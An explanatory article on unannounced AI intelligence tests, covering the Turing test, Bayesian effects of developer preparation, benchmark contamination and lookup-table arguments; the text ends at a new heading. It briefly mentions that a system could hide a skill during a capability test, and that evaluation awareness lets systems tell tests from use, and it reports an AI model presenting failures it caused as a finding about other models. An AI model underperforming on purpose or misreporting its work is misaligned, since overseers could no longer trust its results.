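# Unannounced tests of general intelligence in AI systems

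## What a test of general intelligence infers, and what can be kept secret about it

A test of general intelligence uses a small sample of behaviour as evidence of broad ability. General intelligence here means competence across many kinds of task, including kinds that nobody built or trained the system to do. Psychologists have given such tests to people for more than a century, and AI researchers now give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An unannounced test is one that the system cannot tell is a test. The case for testing this way starts from the problem that a familiar format lets the system's makers prepare for an ordinary test, and an obvious examination setting lets the system recognise that it is being tested.

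### From a few answers to a broad ability

Part of the inference is sampling. Suppose an examiner draws 20 tasks at random from a large pool and the system solves all 20. A system that fails 14% of the pool would do this only about one time in twenty (0.86 to the power 20 is roughly 0.05), so the examiner can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 14%. This conclusion applies only to the pool. General intelligence concerns tasks outside any pool the examiner could list, so the examiner must also assume that whatever produced the right answers in the sample would produce right answers on quite different tasks.

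That premise has decent support for people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) recounts how the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in the early twentieth century that people's results on seemingly unrelated tests were correlated, and proposed a single general factor behind them. Chollet also explains why people take good chess as a sign of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability to learn that would have worked for other things too. A chess program's skill comes from its programmers' intelligence, and the program may have no other skills.

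The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) make the same point in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* about IQ tests, on which language models already score above the human average. They argue that performance on such puzzles at best correlates with one wider capacity in one species. Whether it does so in a machine depends on how the machine got its answers. Foreknowledge, meaning anything the developer or the system knows about a test before or while the system takes it, can change how the machine gets its answers and so weaken the inference from its score to a wider capacity.

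All of this concerns capability tests, which measure what a system can do, rather than tests of tendencies, which measure what it is inclined to do. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a system has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried. A model may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon and still refuse to do it. In practice, tendencies also affect capability scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes tests for four tendencies, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in ways that their tendencies predicted. For example, where wrong answers are not penalized, a system that declines to guess scores lower than an equally able one that guesses freely.

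Success in a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. A right answer shows that the system could do the task, unless it guessed or copied. A wrong answer may mean that the system could not do the task or only that it did not. A system that recognises an examiner can behave better than usual in a test of conduct. In a capability test, it cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks, so it can only mislead the examiner by hiding a skill it has.

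### Turing's game and Armstrong's complaint

The best-known test of machine intelligence is the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In its first form, an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and must work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The questions could cover almost any field of human activity, but the interrogator could not demand practical demonstrations. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines; a chess problem; and an addition sum, which the witness gets wrong after a pause of about 30 seconds. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would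 have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *The flawed Turing test* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that the game's lack of a syllabus is not a strong defence against preparation. He began from Campbell's law, the observation that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more others adjust their behaviour to it and the less accurately it measures what it was meant to.

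His first example is a school inspector assessing the all-round education of a group of 14-year-olds. They contrast the factions of the French Revolution with ease, quickly answer questions about prime numbers and play passable pieces from *Die Zauberflöte*. Then the inspector learns that the principal expected these questions, because the inspector seldom varies them, and that the school has taught nothing else for three years. The answers still show some ability in the three subjects, but the inspector can no longer use them to judge the rest of the children's education.

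In the second, opposite example, nobody has heard of the Turing test, and someone builds an AI to track rats across a city. An examiner gives it a Turing test, and it passes. Armstrong would conclude that the rat-tracker was very likely a genuine intelligence, since nothing in its design aimed at conversation and the skill must have come from something broader. In the actual world, nearly everyone has heard of the test, so he expected the first machines to pass it to be designed for that purpose and perhaps good at little else. In the comments, he compared this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose scores track intelligence among people who have not trained for it.

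Later results do not fit that forecast neatly. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports five-minute, three-party games in which each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at once. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 is a general-purpose model, so in that respect it resembles the rat-tracker more than the drilled schoolchildren. But its training consisted largely of predicting human writing, which is close to the skill under test, and it reached 73% only when its prompt told it to play a young, introverted character who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the character, its rate fell to 36%. The researchers chose that prompt after trying five prompts and seven models, which is a small amount of the kind of preparation Armstrong had in mind.

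Armstrong's remedy was to devise more varied tests like the Turing test and keep them secret. Machine learning researchers already score models on examples held back from training. Armstrong wanted to hold back whole tests in the same way, and to have examiners change the conditions, add requirements and even be unfair, so that designers could not have planned for what their system would face.

### Whether a Turing judge already asks the unforeseeable

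Several readers replied that the Turing test already includes this remedy, because the judge may ask anything, including questions no entrant could have prepared for. The machine may have trouble with such a question, but so will the human witness, and the judge can then compare how they respond. Another commenter added that the comparison with the schoolchildren would be fair only if the organisers of a Turing test published a short list of permitted topics.

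The argument is stronger because the judge can ask follow-up questions. One reader proposed asking which is heavier, a big toe or a 747; then which is heavier, a symphony or a sonnet; then which of those two questions is better at exposing a computer. A designer who relies on stored replies might cover a thousand opening questions. But the third question depends on the first two, so the designer would now have to cover a million pairs, and the conversation can continue for much longer. On this view, only something with real understanding could keep giving good answers.

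Armstrong was less sure, because Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had shocked him. He had not thought a machine could be so good with language and so incompetent at everything else. His critic replied that *Jeopardy!* is not adaptive, since nobody can change the later clues in response to Watson's earlier answers. Armstrong agreed that Watson could not pass a Turing test and argued only that one should not rule out training a system specifically for that test too. In a follow-up post, *General intelligence test* (2013), whose title proposes "no domains of stupidity" as a criterion, he suggested that the space of human conversations might be smaller than it looks, given the millions of examples that people write every hour.

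An unrestricted test is still fairly predictable when the judge is incurious and has only five minutes. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators could say anything, but they made small talk about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The few who said something bizarre, or tried the tricks people use to make chatbots break their instructions, were right most often. Time also matters. In Temtsin's *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which set no time limit, only one participant mistook the language model for the human, although the model was the older GPT-4 and the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

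Armstrong's main proposal, though, was to depart from the agreed format, because designers can foresee that the test will be a typed conversation of roughly known length in which the machine has to seem human. The examiner might insist on speech and give the machine time to find voice software, extend the deadline without asking, offer a bet with real money, or demand a video on a set theme. A reader of the second post objected that a conversation can already cover practical problems. Armstrong replied that describing an action as well as a human could is often much easier than performing it, which Turing's rules don't allow.

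A single test samples only one task, but the designer has to prepare for every task the examiner might have chosen. The wider that range, the less a narrow system can rely on preparation, and the more strongly a pass on the chosen task suggests general intelligence. As Armstrong put it in the follow-up, fewer restrictions on the potential test make the actual test more informative. His critics seem right that a good judge's particular questions are unforeseeable, but Armstrong also seems right that the kind of task has been foreseeable since 1950.

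One reader objected that many humans would fail such a test, and that many would lose the bets too. The reader's example was a mute person taken off the street and required to download voice software and use it without arousing the judge's suspicion. Another complained of a "Turing Test of the gaps", in which the examiner moves to musical composition once machines can chat, and to calculus once they can compose. A defender of Armstrong replied that no single failure need count. A person may have no ear for music, so the examiner tries something else, looking for a pattern of inability that no human would show.

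Armstrong conceded that his criteria were unfair to the machine and that he knew of no method that would both reject impostors and accept genuine cases. A pass under shifting rules is still strong evidence of general intelligence, but a failure is only weak evidence against it until someone shows that ordinary people can cope with those rules. Turing had said much the same of his own game, which he thought might be unfair to a machine that thinks differently from humans, though this would not matter if the machine played well anyway.

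An examiner can check that last condition. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small interactive games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. The foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, tried each game on ten members of the public and considered including it only if at least two solved every level at first sight.

### Items, kind and occasion

Armstrong and his critics partly misunderstood each other because "secret" can refer to several things. An examiner can hide the items (the particular questions), or the kind of task, so that nobody knows whether to expect conversation, geometry or bookkeeping. An examiner can also hide the occasion, so that the system cannot tell it is being tested. The examiner can keep each of these secret from the developer, the system, or both.

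| | Secret from the developer | Secret from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Nobody who built or configured the system has seen the questions | The questions are absent from its training data and from anything it can search |
| Kind of task | Nobody could have trained or equipped the system for tasks of this sort | The system has had no practice at tasks of this sort |
| Occasion | The developer does not know when or where the test takes place | The system cannot tell the test from the real requests it handles |

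Keeping a test's items private does not conceal what kind of items they are. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier tests, present grids of coloured cells, encoded as whole numbers, from which the test-taker must infer a rule. The official scoring used private puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it did not name the test in its prompt or explain which colour each number stands for. The model still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its written reasoning. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model. Gemini 3 could have had ample practice at such puzzles without seeing any of the private ones.

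Nor does hiding the kind hide the occasion. For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation made its private games deliberately unlike the 25 it published, with little overlap in how they work. Yet the prompt for every official run opens by telling the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. No model could mistake that for a customer's request. (The games themselves are no longer out of reach. The leading models scored below 1% in March 2026, and by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model had reached 62.7% on one of the private sets.)

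An examiner can hide the fact that a test is taking place while using a question that is already public. Suppose an examiner copies a question from a well-known published exam and slips it in among a user's ordinary requests for help with spreadsheets. The system may not detect the test and still give an answer it absorbed in training. Armstrong's remedy keeps the task secret but not the test itself. His examiner gives the machine a strange task without warning, but the machine can tell it is being tested. The remedy therefore doesn't address what researchers now call evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

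Chollet distinguishes "system-centric" generalization, which is success in situations new to the system, from "developer-aware" generalization, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developer. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. The program had no past experience, but its author, Thomas Evans, knew what such puzzles were like and had worked out how to solve them. In Chollet's view, the developer was therefore the one taking the test. Chollet concludes that test tasks should be unknown to both the system and its developer.

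A modern version occurred during early trials of ARC-AGI-3. The foundation hired researchers to write harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and manages its inputs and tools, and showed them three of the public games. With one harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The model was unchanged, and the gain came from strategy that people had written into the harness.

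In the reverse case, which is also common, the system is told about a test that its developer may not know about. Outside researchers can test a released model without telling the company that made it, and their interrogators can make up questions on the spot. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made up their own questions, but the basic prompt opened by telling the models that they were about to take part in a Turing test.

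## How a developer's foreknowledge weakens a test result

Armstrong's school inspector stopped trusting the children's answers after learning that the principal had expected the questions, because a badly educated class could then have given the same answers. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, measures how much this weakens the answers as evidence of a good education.

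### What a pass is worth

Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are general and 900 are narrow, with a skill or two and no broad ability. An examiner who picks one blindly has a 10% chance of picking a general system. Suppose that general systems pass a certain test 90% of the time, and that narrow systems pass it 2% of the time if nobody has prepared them for it. If all 1,000 take the test, 90 general systems pass and so do 18 narrow ones. A system that passes is therefore general with a probability of 90/108, or 83%. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

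P(general | pass) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 0.83

If developers prepare every narrow system so well that it also passes 90% of the time, 810 narrow systems pass alongside the same 90 general ones. General systems then make up 90 of the 900 that pass, or 10%, which is the same share as before the test.

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. In the first case, a general system was 45 times more likely to pass than a narrow one (0.90/0.02), and in the second, both were equally likely to pass. General systems passed equally often in both cases, so a pass lost its value as evidence only because narrow systems passed more often. A test that general systems pass more reliably would therefore help the examiner little. If they always passed and prepared narrow systems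 still passed 90% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that a system is general from 10% to only 11%.

A developer's foreknowledge can also make a failure uninformative. When nobody has prepared for the test, a failure cuts the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 1%. But if preparation lets narrow systems pass as often as general ones, they also fail as often, so a failure leaves the probability at 10%.

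Examiners rarely know whether a developer prepared, so they have to average over the possibilities. With the same pass rates as before:

| Chance that a narrow system's developer prepared it | Narrow systems that pass | Probability that a system that passes is general |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 83% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 48% |
| 50% | 46% | 18% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% |

High scores on many well-known tests can be much weaker evidence of general intelligence than they look, because the developer may have prepared the system for all of them. If nobody has prepared the system and the test results are independent, the probability that it is generally intelligent is 83% after one pass and over 99% after two. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer of a narrow system prepared it for every well-known test, and otherwise for none. The probability is then 48% after one pass and just under 53%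 after two. No number of further passes would raise it above 53%, because a thoroughly prepared narrow system would pass those tests as well.

As with the drilled schoolchildren, a pass may still show that the system can do the specific task tested. In some cases it doesn't show even that, depending on how the developer's foreknowledge got into the system.

### How foreknowledge gets in

Foreknowledge weakens a test result most directly when the developer trains the model for the test. A developer who knows that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) consists of school arithmetic or bug fixes can collect thousands of similar problems and train the model on them. The resulting skill is real, and the training need not involve cheating, since the developer may never have seen the test questions.

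A developer can also prepare without training for the test, by making several versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score. Suppose each of 50 versions of a narrow system has an independent 2% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An examiner who sees only the released version will think a narrow system had only a 2% chance of producing that result. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, but it grows with every version the developer tries.

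Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data or in sources it can search, also weakens a test result. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which includes published benchmarks and discussions of them, so contamination can be unintentional. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the common defence of deleting training text that shares too many sequences of words with a benchmark. This can miss reworded copies. Contamination does more damage than practice, because a system that remembers an answer may be unable to do even the task being tested.

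A developer can still receive test questions that were kept off the internet, because an examiner has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs only there. Zhang and colleagues thought that companies typically do not train on questions sent this way, but they held back a few problems in case the others leaked.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two maxims from the 1970s predict where this will happen. Campbell's law, Armstrong's starting point, comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell and holds that heavy reliance on a number corrupts the number and distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, proposed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a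 target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In AI testing, Goodhart's law applies to the link between a test score and broad ability. That link may hold well among systems whose developers never thought about the test. Once developers aim at the score, they find ways to raise it without improving other abilities, and in the worked example the pass rate of narrow systems rises from 2% towards 90%. This can happen without dishonesty, because choosing the best-scoring of 50 versions is enough to weaken the link.

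Under Campbell's law, the tests people care about most will also become unreliable first, and their use will distort the work they are meant to measure. If customers and investors judge models by a coding benchmark, developers will put effort into the sort of coding it covers at the expense of other work, so the benchmark will change the direction of AI development as well as mislead outsiders about it.

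Neither law gives the size of the effect, which could be anything from negligible to total. Researchers usually measure it by writing new questions as similar as possible to the old ones and comparing the scores.

### The same test with new questions

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without using language models, and called the result GSM1k.

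"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" compares models' scores on GSM8k, a published set of math problems, with their scores on a new set. The comparison is only as good as the match in difficulty, so the new problems were matched to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. Nineteen people were shown sets of five problems and paid for spotting the one new problem in each. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two language models that either predated GSM8k's publication or were trained only on earlier data did about equally well on both sets.

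The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did better on the old problems at almost every size. Zhang and colleagues also tested some little-known models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. Many of these did substantially worse on the new problems, which the researchers took as evidence of Goodhart's law. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to drop more, so memorization probably explains part of the gap, though the correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

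The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved over half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the explanation that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has also seen the answers, though the leading companies may instead have cleaned their data better. They pointed out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can show no drop and still have contaminated training data.

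Like ARC's private puzzles, GSM1k used new questions of the same kind, so a model trained on a million school word problems would do equally well on the old and new questions. Comparing the two scores detects only memorization of particular questions, or training so close to them that it does not help with similar ones.

That was in 2024, when models were much weaker than today's. Newer comparisons are less reassuring about leading models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo built by slightly changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. Scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points, well beyond the worst drop on GSM1k. The drops on the two benchmarks are not strictly comparable, because a small change can more easily make a programming task harder. Unless people find the changed tasks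 as easy as the originals, some of the fall may come from added difficulty.

The paper distinguishes this pattern, which it calls "benchmaxxing", from "benchleaking", in which a model has been exposed to the test content itself. It looked for benchleaking in base models, which have learned from an initial mass of text but have not yet been trained to be assistants. Some reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. An assistant built on such a model has also been exposed to the test content, however careful its later training is.

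Researchers can also look for memorisation without comparing scores. For example, they can hide part of a test item, such as one of the multiple-choice options, and ask the model to fill it in. A model that has never seen the item should seldom succeed unless the rest of the question gives the missing part away. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this method on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden parts much less often in newly generated problems than in existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones, probably because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove that a model has memorised the item. A model that has memorised a question might well have solved it without having seen it before, as the leading models apparently did with arithmetic.

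### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

The best-documented decline of a benchmark is that of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports in public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a fix that passes every one of the automated tests, which it never sees. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after experts had removed faulty tasks from an older collection. Developers soon quoted scores on it in most major model announcements, and OpenAI used this kind of measurement to help decide how dangerous its own models might be. These uses made the benchmark a strong candidate for the distortion Campbell described.

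In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

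That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. A gifted programmer who had never seen the later version would almost certainly have failed. A model is more likely to pass this task from memory than from skill, so by Bayes' rule, its success is a reason to trust the rest of its score less.

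To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized details. In the strongest cases, a further model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's identification number alone. So all three had been trained on at least some of the material. The audit did not establish how many points this had added to each model's score, and a model that recalls a fix under 15 turns of questioning may not recall it while working normally.

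OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same search had found fewer and milder cases of recall. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reported that an automated pipeline with human supervision judged 200 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

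Most of the faults were again tests that were too strict or tasks that left out requirements, and foreknowledge was not the main complaint. But these faults make foreknowledge more valuable. When a task description leaves out something the grader checks for, a model that has seen the grader's answer has an advantage that skill can't match. To score 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken, models must also have passed many of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably needed no foreknowledge, because the tests were lax enough to accept incomplete fixes.

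### A tie on the index and a gap at work

If preparation inflates benchmark scores, two models with equal scores may differ a good deal on work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. In November 2026, Hong (2026) found such a gap in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On Epoch's tasks, which were graded by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable averaged 17 points higher. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

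An obvious explanation is that OpenAI had prepared its model for benchmarks more than Anthropic had. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists such preparation among the reasons why benchmarks and real work diverge, and compares it, as Armstrong did, to coaching for the SAT. It also gives reasons unrelated to preparation. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and their makers often choose a difficulty that separates new models from old ones rather than models from people. Epoch's tasks include designing graphics and planning research, and models did worse where the work called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, the earlier GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A benchmark with one correct answer per question would seldom expose that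 kind of mistake.

Two models can also reach the same average with different skills. Lee broke down the index for the previous pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable on software engineering, 164 to 167. If the newer models have similar profiles, an office with little use for advanced mathematics will get less from Astra than the index suggests, even if neither company prepared for the tests.

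Other results fit a difference in skills better than a difference in preparation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. GDPx came out in the same month as the model, so OpenAI had little time to prepare for it. If the model had ranked high on older benchmarks because of practice, it should have ranked lower on GDPx.

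Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% in Epoch's previous round, in October. If OpenAI had long been preparing its models for benchmarks more heavily than Anthropic, some difference should have appeared then. The number of tasks is also small. The October round had 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In a set that size, each task accounts for about nine points of a simple average, so a few tasks that happened to suit Fable could produce much of a 17-point gap.

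Epoch's comparison cannot settle the matter because its tasks are both new and a different kind of work from the benchmarks. An examiner could separate the effects of these two differences by giving both models new questions of the kinds the index already covers, as Zhang and colleagues did for arithmetic. If Astra's scores fell and Fable's held, that would suggest contamination or very close preparation. If neither model's scores fell, the kind of work would be the more likely cause, although broad practice on the index's kinds of questions would produce the same result.

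## Questions that could not have been prepared for

A correct answer to a question that nobody could have foreseen is strong evidence that a system is general, because few narrow systems would give one. A developer can prepare a narrow system by storing answers in it or by building it to work them out. Storing answers won't work if the examiner can ask enough different questions. A narrow system that works out its answers is harder to rule out, because it can sometimes answer a question that nobody foresaw.

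### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test only by looking up stored conversations. A large and clever team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second line. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the judge arrived.

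Block was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity but is not intelligent, so he concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. His argument only requires the machine to be conceivable, but an examiner needs to know whether a real system could work this way, which depends on how large the table would have to be.

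If the judge and the machine exchange 200 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 1,000²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰⁰, possible word sequences. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that stored one sequence on every atom would hold about one in every 10⁵²⁰ of them.

This count is too high, since most of those sequences are gibberish. English carries about five bits of information per word, which leaves around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible sequences of 200 words. The table also only needs to branch on what the judge says, because the programmers choose the machine's replies. If the judge types half the words, about 10¹⁵⁰ possibilities remain, which is still 10⁷⁰ for every atom in the observable universe.

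Block knew his machine would be enormous. He considered the reply that intelligence means responding sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. He answered that this reply concedes his point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, instead attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour.

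Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questioned whether the machine is unintelligent. Someone might generate the table automatically by working out in advance every reply of a program that models a human mind. McDermott saw no reason to call the program intelligent but not the table. He also pointed out that the table can pass only if the test has a fixed time limit and the judges cannot compare notes. Armstrong's examiner, who extends the deadline without asking, would therefore defeat the table once its entries ran out.

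The counting argument shows only that a program could not store a reply to every sequence. Block described a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, that imitates a psychiatrist. It looks for key words, so it answers "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program can reply to any of the 10⁶⁰⁰ sequences because its replies suit almost any remark. An unforeseen question is therefore a good test only if the right answer depends on the details of the question.

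Answering a question without a stored answer is not enough to show general intelligence. A pocket calculator can add any two numbers of up to eight digits, about 10¹⁶ possible sums, without storing any of the answers. Its maker only had to foresee that people would ask for sums, not which ones.

### The Turing test as an interactive proof

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepted that Block's machine is conceivable but argued that a short conversation could rule it out in practice. In an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science, one party convinces another by answering randomly chosen questions, with a small and calculable chance of error.

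In one example, Peter claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. Victoria cannot check this herself, so she secretly picks one network at random, scrambles its labels and asks him which one she started with. If the structures differ, Peter can work out the answer. If they are the same, the scrambled copy contains no clue and he has to guess, and he would guess correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The procedure fails if Peter can find out or predict Victoria's choices.

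In Shieber's version of the Turing test, the examiner draws conversations at random from all possible ones. Suppose a system counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in at least half of them. The examiner tries k conversations and passes the system if it responds sensibly in more than 75%. A system below the halfway mark then has this chance of passing:

P(false pass) < e^(−k/16)

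The limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The actual chance can be much lower than the limit. A system that succeeds in exactly half of all conversations has about one chance in 3.5 million of succeeding in at least 75 out of 100.

A system could store replies for the 100 conversations in the sample, but to cover half of all possible conversations, it would need storage that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber put the capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, a deliberately high estimate. A table of that size could cover half of all conversations only up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table needed for 800-word conversations would exceed that.

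Shieber called the interactive proof an analogy and claimed only to have answered Block's objection. His argument depends on a limit on physical storage and on the premise that a system is intelligent if it can converse sensibly without exponential storage. For today's language models, the argument depends mostly on that premise, because they are far too small to be Block's table. Sceptics suspect them of extensive practice at conversation rather than of storing every possible one.

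The formula also requires a random sample of questions, which human judges do not provide. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, so a developer could have focused its preparation on that. A skilled judge may do better than random sampling, since the judge can use each question to probe a weakness that earlier answers exposed.

Outsiders cannot tell from a transcript whether the judge's questions were random and secret. Shieber described the "cooked demo", in which the judge keeps to topics that the program handles well. The resulting transcript looks as impressive as one from an honest test. A published score on a private test has the same problem. Readers have to trust the examiner's account of what the developer knew, or question the system themselves.

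Unforeseen questions also don't show who is answering. Block described a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly without any skill at chess, however original their moves are. An examiner must therefore make sure that a narrow system is not passing the questions to a person or a more general system.

### Ability relative to an evaluator

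Shieber's examiner follows one fixed procedure. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) makes the examiner part of the definition of ability. The idea comes from pseudorandomness, the study of sequences that look random to a given observer. A coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land.

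In their framework, a capability is a distribution of questions and acceptable answers. An evaluator asks a series of questions, and may base each one on earlier replies. It then accepts or rejects the respondent as having the capability. The evaluator fails to distinguish a model from the real capability if

|P(evaluator accepts the model) − P(evaluator accepts the real capability)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number chosen beforehand. Suppose an evaluator of legal advice accepts the real capability 95% of the time and a certain model 60% of the time. The difference is 0.35, so the evaluator can tell them apart. A weaker evaluator that only asks for definitions might accept both 95% of the time. The model would then count as competent relative to the weaker evaluator and incompetent relative to the stronger one.

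Murty and colleagues regard intelligence as the ability to learn many capabilities, so their full definition covers a class of capabilities. For each one, a learning procedure produces a model from examples, and a second procedure produces an evaluator from different examples. The first procedure is "pseudointelligent" if, with high probability, the evaluator cannot distinguish the model from the real capability.

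A fixed benchmark is a weak evaluator in this framework because it compares replies to stored questions with stored answers. Murty and colleagues argue that examiners' resources, including examples and computing power, should grow along with developers'. They also reject claims of intelligence that rest on a model's assessment of itself, since the evaluator then comes from the model and not from independent examples.

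The framework does not prove that any system is or is not intelligent. Murty and colleagues left it to future work to calculate how many examples an evaluator needs to keep up with a model. They also assume that both the evaluator and the model can draw examples of each capability, which means the model has practised that kind of task before the test. Their definition therefore covers tests whose questions are hidden from the model, but not tests that also hide the kind of task.

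### Tasks generated at random

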